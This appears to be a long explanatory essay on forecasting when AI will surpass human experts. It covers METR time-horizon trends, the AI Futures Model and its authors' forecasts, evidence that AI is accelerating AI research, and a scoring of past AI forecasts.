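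The ECI did not rise faster when the loss began to fall faster. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that this might be because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This is still a hypothesis. The loss data are fairly good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but nobody has proposed a level of loss at which AI surpasses people.

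### No agreed target

A time horizon is at least measured in human working time, but it doesn't define the point at which AI surpasses the smartest humans. METR compares AI with skilled professionals, and an AI that can do a year of their work is not necessarily better than the best of them. A horizon of a thousand work-years isn't a clearer target, because no one person could finish such a task and METR could not time anyone doing it. A team could finish it, but METR excludes work that people can easily split into independent pieces.

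The date also depends on the required success rate. Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, five times its 80% horizon. Extending the same S-shaped curve to 99% gives a horizon of about four minutes. The one-year target is nearly 15 doublings from there, and at the 131-day rate AI would reach it in 2031 instead of 2029. This calculation is rough, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because a few broken tasks could distort them. Even so, the 80% dates are unsuitable for an employer who needs work to be right almost every time.

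### Why the date may be too early

METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work because they come with clear instructions and a computer can score the results. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. METR itself reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass the tests in a popular benchmark (METR, *Notes*). For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

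Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap using data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, horizons on the companies' own work were 33 and 41 times shorter than those he extrapolated from METR's chart. For 1 September he extrapolated 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes. A constant 33-fold gap would delay the one-year target by five doublings, or nearly two years at the 131-day rate. Naam thinks the gap is growing. If so, the doubling time for real work is also longer, and the delay could be much greater.

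His comparison is indirect, because he had to estimate METR horizons from ECI scores. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection he discusses. Still, a gap this large is hard to dismiss, and it is consistent with the poor grades Epoch's staff gave the best models on office work.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields outside software, such as self-driving and using a computer. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all paid work. A field whose horizon is a thousand times shorter than software's is about ten doublings behind, which is 3.6 years at 131 days per doubling and 5.4 years at 196.

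Part of the recent growth may also have been unusually easy. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has advanced much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons have multiplied by ten. GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude Sonnet 3.7's was an hour in early 2025, so models made these easier gains in the same years that give the shortest doubling times.

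Reinforcement learning may have given another temporary boost. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that companies were quickly raising their spending on it to the level of pretraining, after which it could grow only as fast as everything else. In the long run, this would put progress less than a year ahead of the older trend. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* expects a slower pace from 2026 or 2027, though its median forecast still puts AGI only three years away. If the doubling time were 131 days until May 2028 and one year after that, AI would reach the one-year target in early 2032, more than two years later than in the table.

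### Why the date may be too late

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the ECI began to rise 90% faster in April 2024 and that METR's horizon began to grow 40% faster that October. Extrapolating the older trends would therefore have given dates that were too late. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures and found no acceleration in one of them, a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

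AI may now be speeding up its own development, which the next section covers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed evidence, though Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. If the time horizon grew twice as fast, every wait in the table would halve.

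The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that this is a new kind of acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, he observes that OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. These were not two industry-wide accelerations, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI, without much help from AI systems doing research.

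If growth keeps accelerating, the standard formula can give dates that are far too late. Suppose the first doubling takes 131 days and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last. AI would then reach the one-year target in August 2028, and in December 2029 its horizon would become infinite, so it could do a task of any length. In 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the data much better than this kind of curve, but the data ended in March of that year.

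Two smaller biases also make the forecast dates too late. METR publishes horizons only for public models, and AI companies have stronger models they haven't released. An AI also might not need a one-year horizon to do a year's work, because a person or another AI could divide much of it into shorter tasks.

### Chips, power, data and money

Much of AI's progress has come from companies using more computing power, which they can't keep increasing at the same rate forever. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that the trend in training compute would last until 2026, when companies would finish their first data-centre campuses of 1 gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor. If the largest campus's power demand then doubled every year, it would reach 8 gigawatts after three years, which is very difficult but imaginable. After ten years it would reach 1,024 gigawatts, about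 twice the average electricity use of the United States.

Money is a similar limit. If a company spends $1 billion on training a model and triples the sum every year, it will be spending $27 billion a year after three years and $59 trillion a year after ten, about half of the world's annual economic output. Investors will have stopped long before then unless AI itself has made the economy much larger. These limits matter little for a forecast of 2029, but they make it hard for the same growth to continue to 2036.

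The supply of human writing also grows too slowly to keep up with the demand for training data. In fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, companies can produce more data by having models generate and solve new problems. Good examples of judgment are harder to produce, so a data shortage would probably slow AI down most in the fields where it is already weakest.

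Better methods can partly make up for these limits. Epoch's *Rosetta Stone* estimates that developers need about six times less computing power each year to reach the same capability. Suppose that companies have also been increasing their computing power fourfold a year, and that the time horizon depends on methods and computing power combined. If the supply of chips then stopped growing, progress would continue at about 56% of its previous rate, and the doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to about 230. Progress would probably slow more than this, because researchers need computing power to find better methods.

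Running the models also costs money, and a long time horizon is of limited use if reaching it takes an enormous budget. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that recent gains mostly come from something other than such spending. One check is whether the cost of completing METR's tasks is doubling faster than the time horizon. If it is, AI is becoming more expensive per hour of human work it replaces, and it could surpass skilled people at a task years before it becomes cheaper than they are. That would delay HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper than human workers, but not TED-AI, which has no cost requirement.

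## How do forecasters model AI that speeds up its own development?

Extrapolating a trend works only while the rate of progress stays roughly the same, and AI may change that rate by doing part of AI research itself. Some forecasters therefore use models in which the rate of progress depends on how capable AI already is. The best known, the AI Futures Model, now gives some of the earliest dates of any method.

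### The feedback loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three steps. More capable AI adds to the labour available for AI research. This labour raises total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments. The effort then produces more capable AI.

AI that improves itself can speed up or slow down, depending on how quickly research gets harder as the easy ideas are used up. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the efficiency of its software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, it takes 75% as long (1.5 ÷ 2). After a first doubling of 12 months, the next would take 9 months and the one after that just under 7, and an endless series of doublings would fit into four years. If each doubling needs 2.5 times as much research as the last, it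 takes 25% longer, so progress slows down even though AI is still improving itself.

A shortage of computing power could prevent the accelerating case, which forecasters call an intelligence explosion. Suppose twice as many AI researchers sharing the same chips get only 1.4 times as much done. If the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, it will take 7% longer. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones well enough to rule out either case. Davidson thinks either outcome is still possible, but adds that fully automating AI research would make progress much faster even if the pace then stopped rising.

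### Earlier models based on computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution. Her main input was the amount of computation the training would need. Nobody knew that amount, so she made several estimates based on biology. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a person learns for about 10⁹ seconds (roughly 30 years), a lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. She put the computation done over evolution at about 10⁴¹ operations, and gave most weight to estimates between these extremes.

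Cotra then projected how quickly chips would get cheaper, algorithms more efficient and budgets larger. Her resulting probability curve had a median of about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 two years later. Companies passed the lifetime figure around 2023 without producing transformative AI, so that estimate was too low for the methods they used.

Cotra's calculation did not include AI speeding up its own development. Davidson's 2023 model, also for Open Philanthropy, added this feedback loop, with AI speeding up research on chips and software as it took over more tasks. The model's inputs included the computation needed for AI that can do all cognitive tasks, how much less is needed for AI that can do 20% of them, the growth of investment, and how well extra labour can make up for scarce computing power. Its outputs were a date and the length of the transition. Davidson's median estimate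 was about three years from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them.

### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model still centres on computing power, but its makers set many of its inputs from measurements of current AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the version they published in August.

The model combines trends in computing power, human research labour and software into one quantity, effective compute. If better algorithms let a company reach the same capability with half the computing power, its effective compute doubles. The model converts effective compute into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with each tenfold increase adding the same number of points. In August the starting score was 161, rising by 15 points a year.

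Next, the model needs the capability threshold for an Automated Coder (AC), an AI that a leading AI company would value more than its human software engineers. The authors estimate this threshold in three ways.

- **Time horizon.** The original version extended METR's measurements until they reached the horizon an AC would need. Nobody knows what horizon that is, and the authors doubt that any finite one is enough. People also disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards, which can change the date enormously.
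- **Coding uplift.** This is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The authors enter today's uplift and how fast it is rising. The model treats coding as a range of tasks that AI automates along an S-shaped curve, and works out when AI could cover the whole range.
- **Revenue.** The leading AI company's annualised revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The authors extend that relationship to the revenue they think a company would have when it first achieved AC.

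Under the revenue method, if an AC corresponds to twenty times today's revenue, the company would need 15 × log₁₀(20), or about 20, more ECI points, which would take 16 months at 15 points a year. The relationship between revenue and ECI may not last, because revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. The AI Futures Project assumes a current rate of 5- to 7-fold a year for the leading company, because it expects Anthropic's tenfold growth to slow soon.

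Each author runs the model separately with each method, then combines the results using their own weights. All three give the most weight to uplift. They think they have a better idea of what uplift an AC would provide than of its time horizon or revenue, and the uplift trend is closer to a simple exponential than the time horizon trend is. The main disadvantage of uplift is that it is harder to measure than time horizons.

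Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him almost the same date. Their agreement is only limited support for that date, because he chose the inputs for all three and the rest of the model is the same. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they accept that they may have been biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of a simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs.

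After AC, progress depends increasingly on research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results. One input is how much more a top researcher achieves than a median one because of better taste. Lifland and Kokotajlo put this at 4 times, and Halstead at 4.35. Another input is how quickly AI's taste improves as AI becomes more capable. At some point, AI passes the best human researchers, and its work then leads to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and finally to superintelligence. In August the authors also accounted for the fact that a better algorithm helps only once a company has trained a model with it, which made very fast transitions less likely.

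The table gives their August forecasts for AC, including the changes they made to the model's results by hand.

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early dates are within six months of each other, but the late ones are 40 years apart. In a reply to a reader, one of the model's authors at the AI Futures Project said one reason for the long right tail is that computing power and human research labour grow more slowly further into the future. If AC hasn't arrived by the time that growth slows, each further step takes longer.

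### A forecast from three numbers

The authors consider a simple version of the uplift method the best simple model for predicting AC. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. Then

time to AC = doubling time × log₂( (uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1) )

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of 5 months for the uplift minus 1. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026 puts AC in May 2028. His date from the full model is earlier, probably partly because uplift in that model grows faster than exponentially as AC approaches.

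Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Wait | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 months | March 2030 |
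| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 100 | 33 months | May 2029 |

The uplift at AC affects the forecast least, although it is the only input nobody can yet observe. Using the full model's median uplift of 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months. The doubling time matters much more because it multiplies the whole wait.

The forecast date for AC is most sensitive to today's uplift when that uplift is small. Raising it from 1.04 to 1.2 brings AC forward by nearly a year, more than raising it from 2 to 4 does. But an ordinary experiment would struggle to distinguish a 4% speed-up from a 20% one. Those two figures come from a METR study in early 2026. METR thought they were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it.

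The 5-month doubling time is also uncertain. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, uplift rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026, which implies a doubling time of about two months, or three and a half after correcting for Claude Mythos Preview being unusually capable for its date. But the earlier figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one was a geometric mean, so some of the rise may come from the difference in measurement. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time than the surveys imply mainly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, believed progress was slower.

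### Adjustments by hand

None of the authors simply adopts the model's output. Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He cited unknown factors in general and the possibility that poor judgment or unreliable motives will hold back AI coding even after AI has enough technical skill. So even in a group that expects AC early, one member left a 20% chance that it would not exist by January 2035.

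Lifland also moved AC later to allow for unknown flaws in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the group's previous model, which gave December 2028 for a similar but somewhat stronger milestone. He moved that date to 2030, which he now thinks was closer to right. Kokotajlo made almost no changes. He moved AC one month earlier because AI progress was running at about 75% of the speed in the group's *AI 2027* scenario, a pace that would put AC in mid-2027.

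The adjustments to the stages after AC mostly shorten them instead. The model leaves out AI that designs better chips or builds factories, both of which would speed up these stages. Halstead allowed for this by giving each simulated future a maximum time from AC to TED-AI, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. In a quarter of the simulations he also set a minimum of six months, in case some research steps can't be sped up.

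The forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, a condition the forecasters made explicit only in August. Some of them had already been assuming this, although their published notes implied that they had allowed for slowdowns. If someone accepts Kokotajlo's 90% chance of AC by April 2030 but sees a 30% chance that governments or companies will delay it beyond that date, the chance that it arrives by then is 0.7 × 90%, or 63%. The gap between the two figures will grow if campaigns for a slowdown succeed, including the forecasters' own proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040.

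### The November update

The August dates were outdated within three months, mainly because METR, after 11 weeks of study, estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

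Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This fits METR's figures, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. They define it roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. The forecasts draw on several methods and, as in August, assume that nobody substantially slows development.

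| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growing share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much uplift each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

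The last method gives the earliest date and is the least convincing. Even in Kokotajlo's version, it discards more than 96% of the simulations and bases its forecast on the rest. When so few simulations match an observation, either the observation or the model may be wrong, and filtering the simulations corrects neither. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in the model but could not reach strong conclusions about them. Their forecast moved later when they kept only simulations that had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May as well, because the speed-up grew more slowly in those simulations.

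The 1.7 figure is uncertain. Lorica notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If AI accounts for 80% of an acceleration of 1.4, AI's effect is only about 1.3. Anthropic's redactions in METR's report make it hard for outsiders to resolve this uncertainty.

Mowshowitz (2026) was less convinced. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many people were reacting to things AI companies had been reporting for months.

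### Is there enough computing power for experiments?

An AI company can run a million copies of a good researcher and still have to wait for its experiments to finish. If experiments limit the pace of progress, extra research labour achieves little.

Davidson thinks METR's findings count against the extreme form of this objection, because Anthropic sped up even though its training compute did not grow faster than before. METR also saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months. Davidson still finds it plausible that computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace. Some new algorithms may also show their advantages only in very large training runs, and companies could not discover those without much more computing power.

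Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause but not the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive, so experimental compute has probably grown unusually fast. Using a model by Greenblatt, Tadepalli estimates that doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

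How much this weakens the case for an early SAR depends on the size of the acceleration. If Anthropic was progressing twice as fast, a factor of 1.24 leaves a factor of 1.6 to explain, and experimental compute would need to be about three times its trend to account for half of the effect. If the acceleration was only 1.4, then 1.24 is well over half of it. However, if AI's usefulness persuaded the company to buy more chips for experiments, AI would be partly responsible for the effect of that compute, which favours the feedback loop.

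### How much faster do researchers work?

Most estimates of uplift come from asking people, who are bad at judging it. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its coarse questions and how it framed them, and noted that earlier research had found that people struggle to answer similar surveys accurately.

Kwa (2026) tries to avoid the problem by using output instead. Anthropic's staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding tools alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This conclusion holds only if AI-written code is as concise and as good as the older code. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, half of the apparent gain disappears. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree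 with the conclusion.

Much higher figures come from informal polls in which Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to report how much the newest model sped up their work. By October they were reporting a 12-fold speedup. Tadepalli tests a lower figure of 7 using Greenblatt's model, which implies that a company with that much speedup should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, to losing its best AI models. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

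OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind. The median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best current AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates from this an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. This figure excludes the contribution of GPT-5.2 itself, which was already a useful coding assistant. Tadepalli thinks the true uplift was higher.

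He also sees evidence in the competition between companies. If progress depended mainly on help from a company's own best AI, the companies with the strongest internal models should have pulled further ahead. Instead, Google DeepMind, which he had written off six months earlier, has largely caught up in public models. This is suggestive, but DeepMind could still be behind on unreleased models.

### Assumptions about the shape of the curve

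*AI 2027* used an earlier model, which titotal, a physicist who blogs under that name, critiqued at length in June 2025. One of the main objections was to a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. The shape of this curve largely determined the result, but titotal saw little evidence for it.

The previous section's example of such a curve began with a horizon of 3.1 hours and a first doubling of 131 days, and reached one working year after about 820 days. If the AI began with a horizon a thousand times shorter, about 11 seconds, and the same first doubling time, it would reach one working year after about 1,140 days. That is a delay of less than 11 months, compared with more than three and a half years on an ordinary exponential. Such a forecast barely depends on how good AI is today, so it is hard to correct with new measurements of AI.

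The authors accepted some of titotal's criticisms and corrected the model, which was one reason Lifland moved his dates later. In December 2025 they replaced it with the AI Futures Model. In the new model, time horizons depend on effective compute instead of the calendar, so they grow more slowly if investment in computing power grows more slowly. The switch to coding uplift in August addressed the objection more directly. The AI Futures Project also expects uplift to grow somewhat faster than exponentially, but the exact shape of that growth matters far less because uplift has only a few doublings left before AC.

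The problem remains because the later stages also need assumptions about how quickly research taste improves and to what extent that improvement can replace experiments. No company has reached those stages, so forecasters have no data for estimating either. Mowshowitz notes that small changes in the rate of acceleration can change the forecast date dramatically.

### From AI research to all expert work

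A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) may still be worse than a good lawyer at law. The AI Futures Model treats getting from SAR to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) as largely a matter of more AI research, so evidence that AI research is speeding up moves the forecast dates for both earlier.

Tadepalli observes that many people with later timelines dispute this step. They think progress in other fields will depend on things a faster research team can't supply, such as data on how skilled people in those fields make decisions. METR studied only whether AI was speeding up AI research, so its findings shouldn't change the minds of people who already expected AI to excel at AI research and then stall in other fields. Tadepalli finds the objection plausible but is undecided.

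Current AI performs best on work that a computer can check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify is about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected it to be only about 4 times longer. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the author thinks the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's. Ramez Naam also found a shorter horizon using company data, but he calculated a much larger shortfall, 33- to 41-fold.

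AI's stronger performance on tasks with checkable results could let it start speeding up its own development sooner, without bringing the same gains to every field. AI research includes a lot of checkable work, such as making a training run cheaper or raising a benchmark score. Much expert work in law, medicine or management has no quick test of quality, and sometimes people learn only years later whether a decision was right.

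The model partly addresses this objection by allowing slow transitions as well as fast ones. Lifland expects data shortages to lengthen timelines "a bit", mainly where AI-generated data can't fully replace real data. The model has no separate input for these shortages and assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms. If a SAR arrived in late 2027 and collecting data from other fields then took eight years, TED-AI would come in late 2035, even though the forecast for AI research had been right.

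## How accurate have AI forecasts been?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2036 yet, but many shorter-range predictions about AI can now be checked. Since 2022, researchers and skilled forecasters have mostly expected too little progress, while company leaders have more often expected too much. These errors are only a limited guide to the next ten years.

### Scoring a probability

Events that a forecaster gives a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so one of them happening doesn't prove the forecaster wrong. Forecasting researchers therefore score the probability itself, usually with one of two formulas.

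Brier score = (*p* − outcome)²

Log score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

Here *p* is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 on both, and higher scores are worse. The Brier score can't exceed 1, but the log score has no upper limit, so a forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0 gets an infinite score if it happens.

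In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters on threats to humanity. One question was whether AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold. The superforecasters' scores are

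Brier: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

Log: −ln(0.023) = 3.8

The table compares them with the experts and with two invented forecasters.

| Forecast | Brier score, event happened | Log score, event happened | Brier score, if it had not | Log score, if it had not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.95 | 3.8 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| 8.6% (experts) | 0.84 | 2.5 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 1.6 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
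| 50% | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.7 |

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes the chance is *q* and states *p* has an expected Brier score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*.

A single bad score proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. Over many similar questions, always answering 2.3% would get a better Brier score than always answering 20% if fewer than about 11% of the events happened. But the gold medal was 8.7 times as likely under the 20% forecast as under the 2.3% one. Someone who knew that one of the two figures was right, and had thought each equally likely to be the right one, should now be about 90% confident in the 20% figure.

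### The 2022 tournament

Three more of the tournament's questions concerned AI benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (knowledge of academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had assigned probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores AI achieved, while experts had assigned 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Across these three questions and the one about the gold medal, the average probability was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts.

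Experts and superforecasters underestimated some technologies but overestimated others. Both groups expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines to be removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually were. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

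Open Philanthropy reviewed an earlier Metaculus contest on AI progress, with prize money, and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks there too. The main evidence against this pattern is the first AI Impacts survey, from 2016, in which 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events after ChatGPT appeared and judged them "just right" overall, though AI still could not fold laundry or play Angry Birds well.

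### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters who expected fast progress were fairly accurate about 2025. Epoch AI reviewed predictions from 421 people, mostly readers and followers of the site AI Digest. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, much earlier than most AI researchers do. The table shows their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
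| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

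The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They underestimated revenue by nearly half, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. Many also assumed that revenue would double or triple, when it grew almost fivefold. Even from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

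Forecasters in the survey also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show much, but the largest error, the 30% forecast, was again an underestimate. Many forecasters had doubted that AI could give non-experts real help with dangerous biology.

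### Forecasts for 2026

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress in 2026. Benjamin Todd, who joined the LEAP forecasting panel in August 2025, was more optimistic than most of its members, but his predictions for 2026 were also too low. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before that deadline.

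Todd gives two reasons for these errors. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he put many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated percentage points as equal steps, which made low scores look further from high ones than they were. AI Digest's respondents did better on FrontierMath. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than the forecast Todd made months later for the end of 2026.

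Revenue beat expectations again. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they were at $100 billion in July. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion for the leading AI companies together may have been too high. Of his five formal forecasts, three are within the ranges he gave or on course to be. In the other two, he expected much slower progress than occurred.

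LEAP's time horizon forecasts began to look too low before the survey closed. When it opened, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. In May, METR measured one of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year (3 hours) and less than half an hour below the forecasts of experts (3.4 hours) and superforecasters (3.5 hours).

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the panel also forecast when the horizon would reach eight hours, with medians of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. If the horizon had kept doubling every 131 days after METR's May measurement, it would have reached eight hours in about November 2026. The experts' median therefore implied that growth would slow sharply almost at once.

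Ajeya Cotra was better placed than most to forecast AI time horizons because she now works at METR, which measures them. In January 2026 she forecast that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. By early March she considered this much too cautious, after METR estimated about 12 hours for a model released only two and a half months after the previous leader.

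She also chose ten tasks and predicted whether AI would do them by the end of 2026. She gave five easier tasks about an 80% chance each and five harder ones about 20%. In August she graded her predictions in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026). AI had clearly done two of the tasks, finishing a Pokémon game about as fast as a ten-year-old might and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematics olympiad. It had probably written a passable visual novel. It had also proved results good enough for a top mathematics journal, but perhaps couldn't write the paper. Nobody had seen an AI organise a wedding for 100 guests, and Cotra couldn't find a clear case of one organising a child's birthday party.

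She concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. The number of milestones reached does not by itself support so strong a conclusion. Her probabilities implied that AI would reach five over the year, or about three by mid-August at an even rate, and it had reached between two and four. Her conclusion depends more on how early AI reached some of them, especially in mathematics. She also warns that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

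### The surprise in mathematics

Forecasters made their largest errors about open mathematics problems. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major one, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that. In November, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem, and Torres reports that the Lean community certified their proof.

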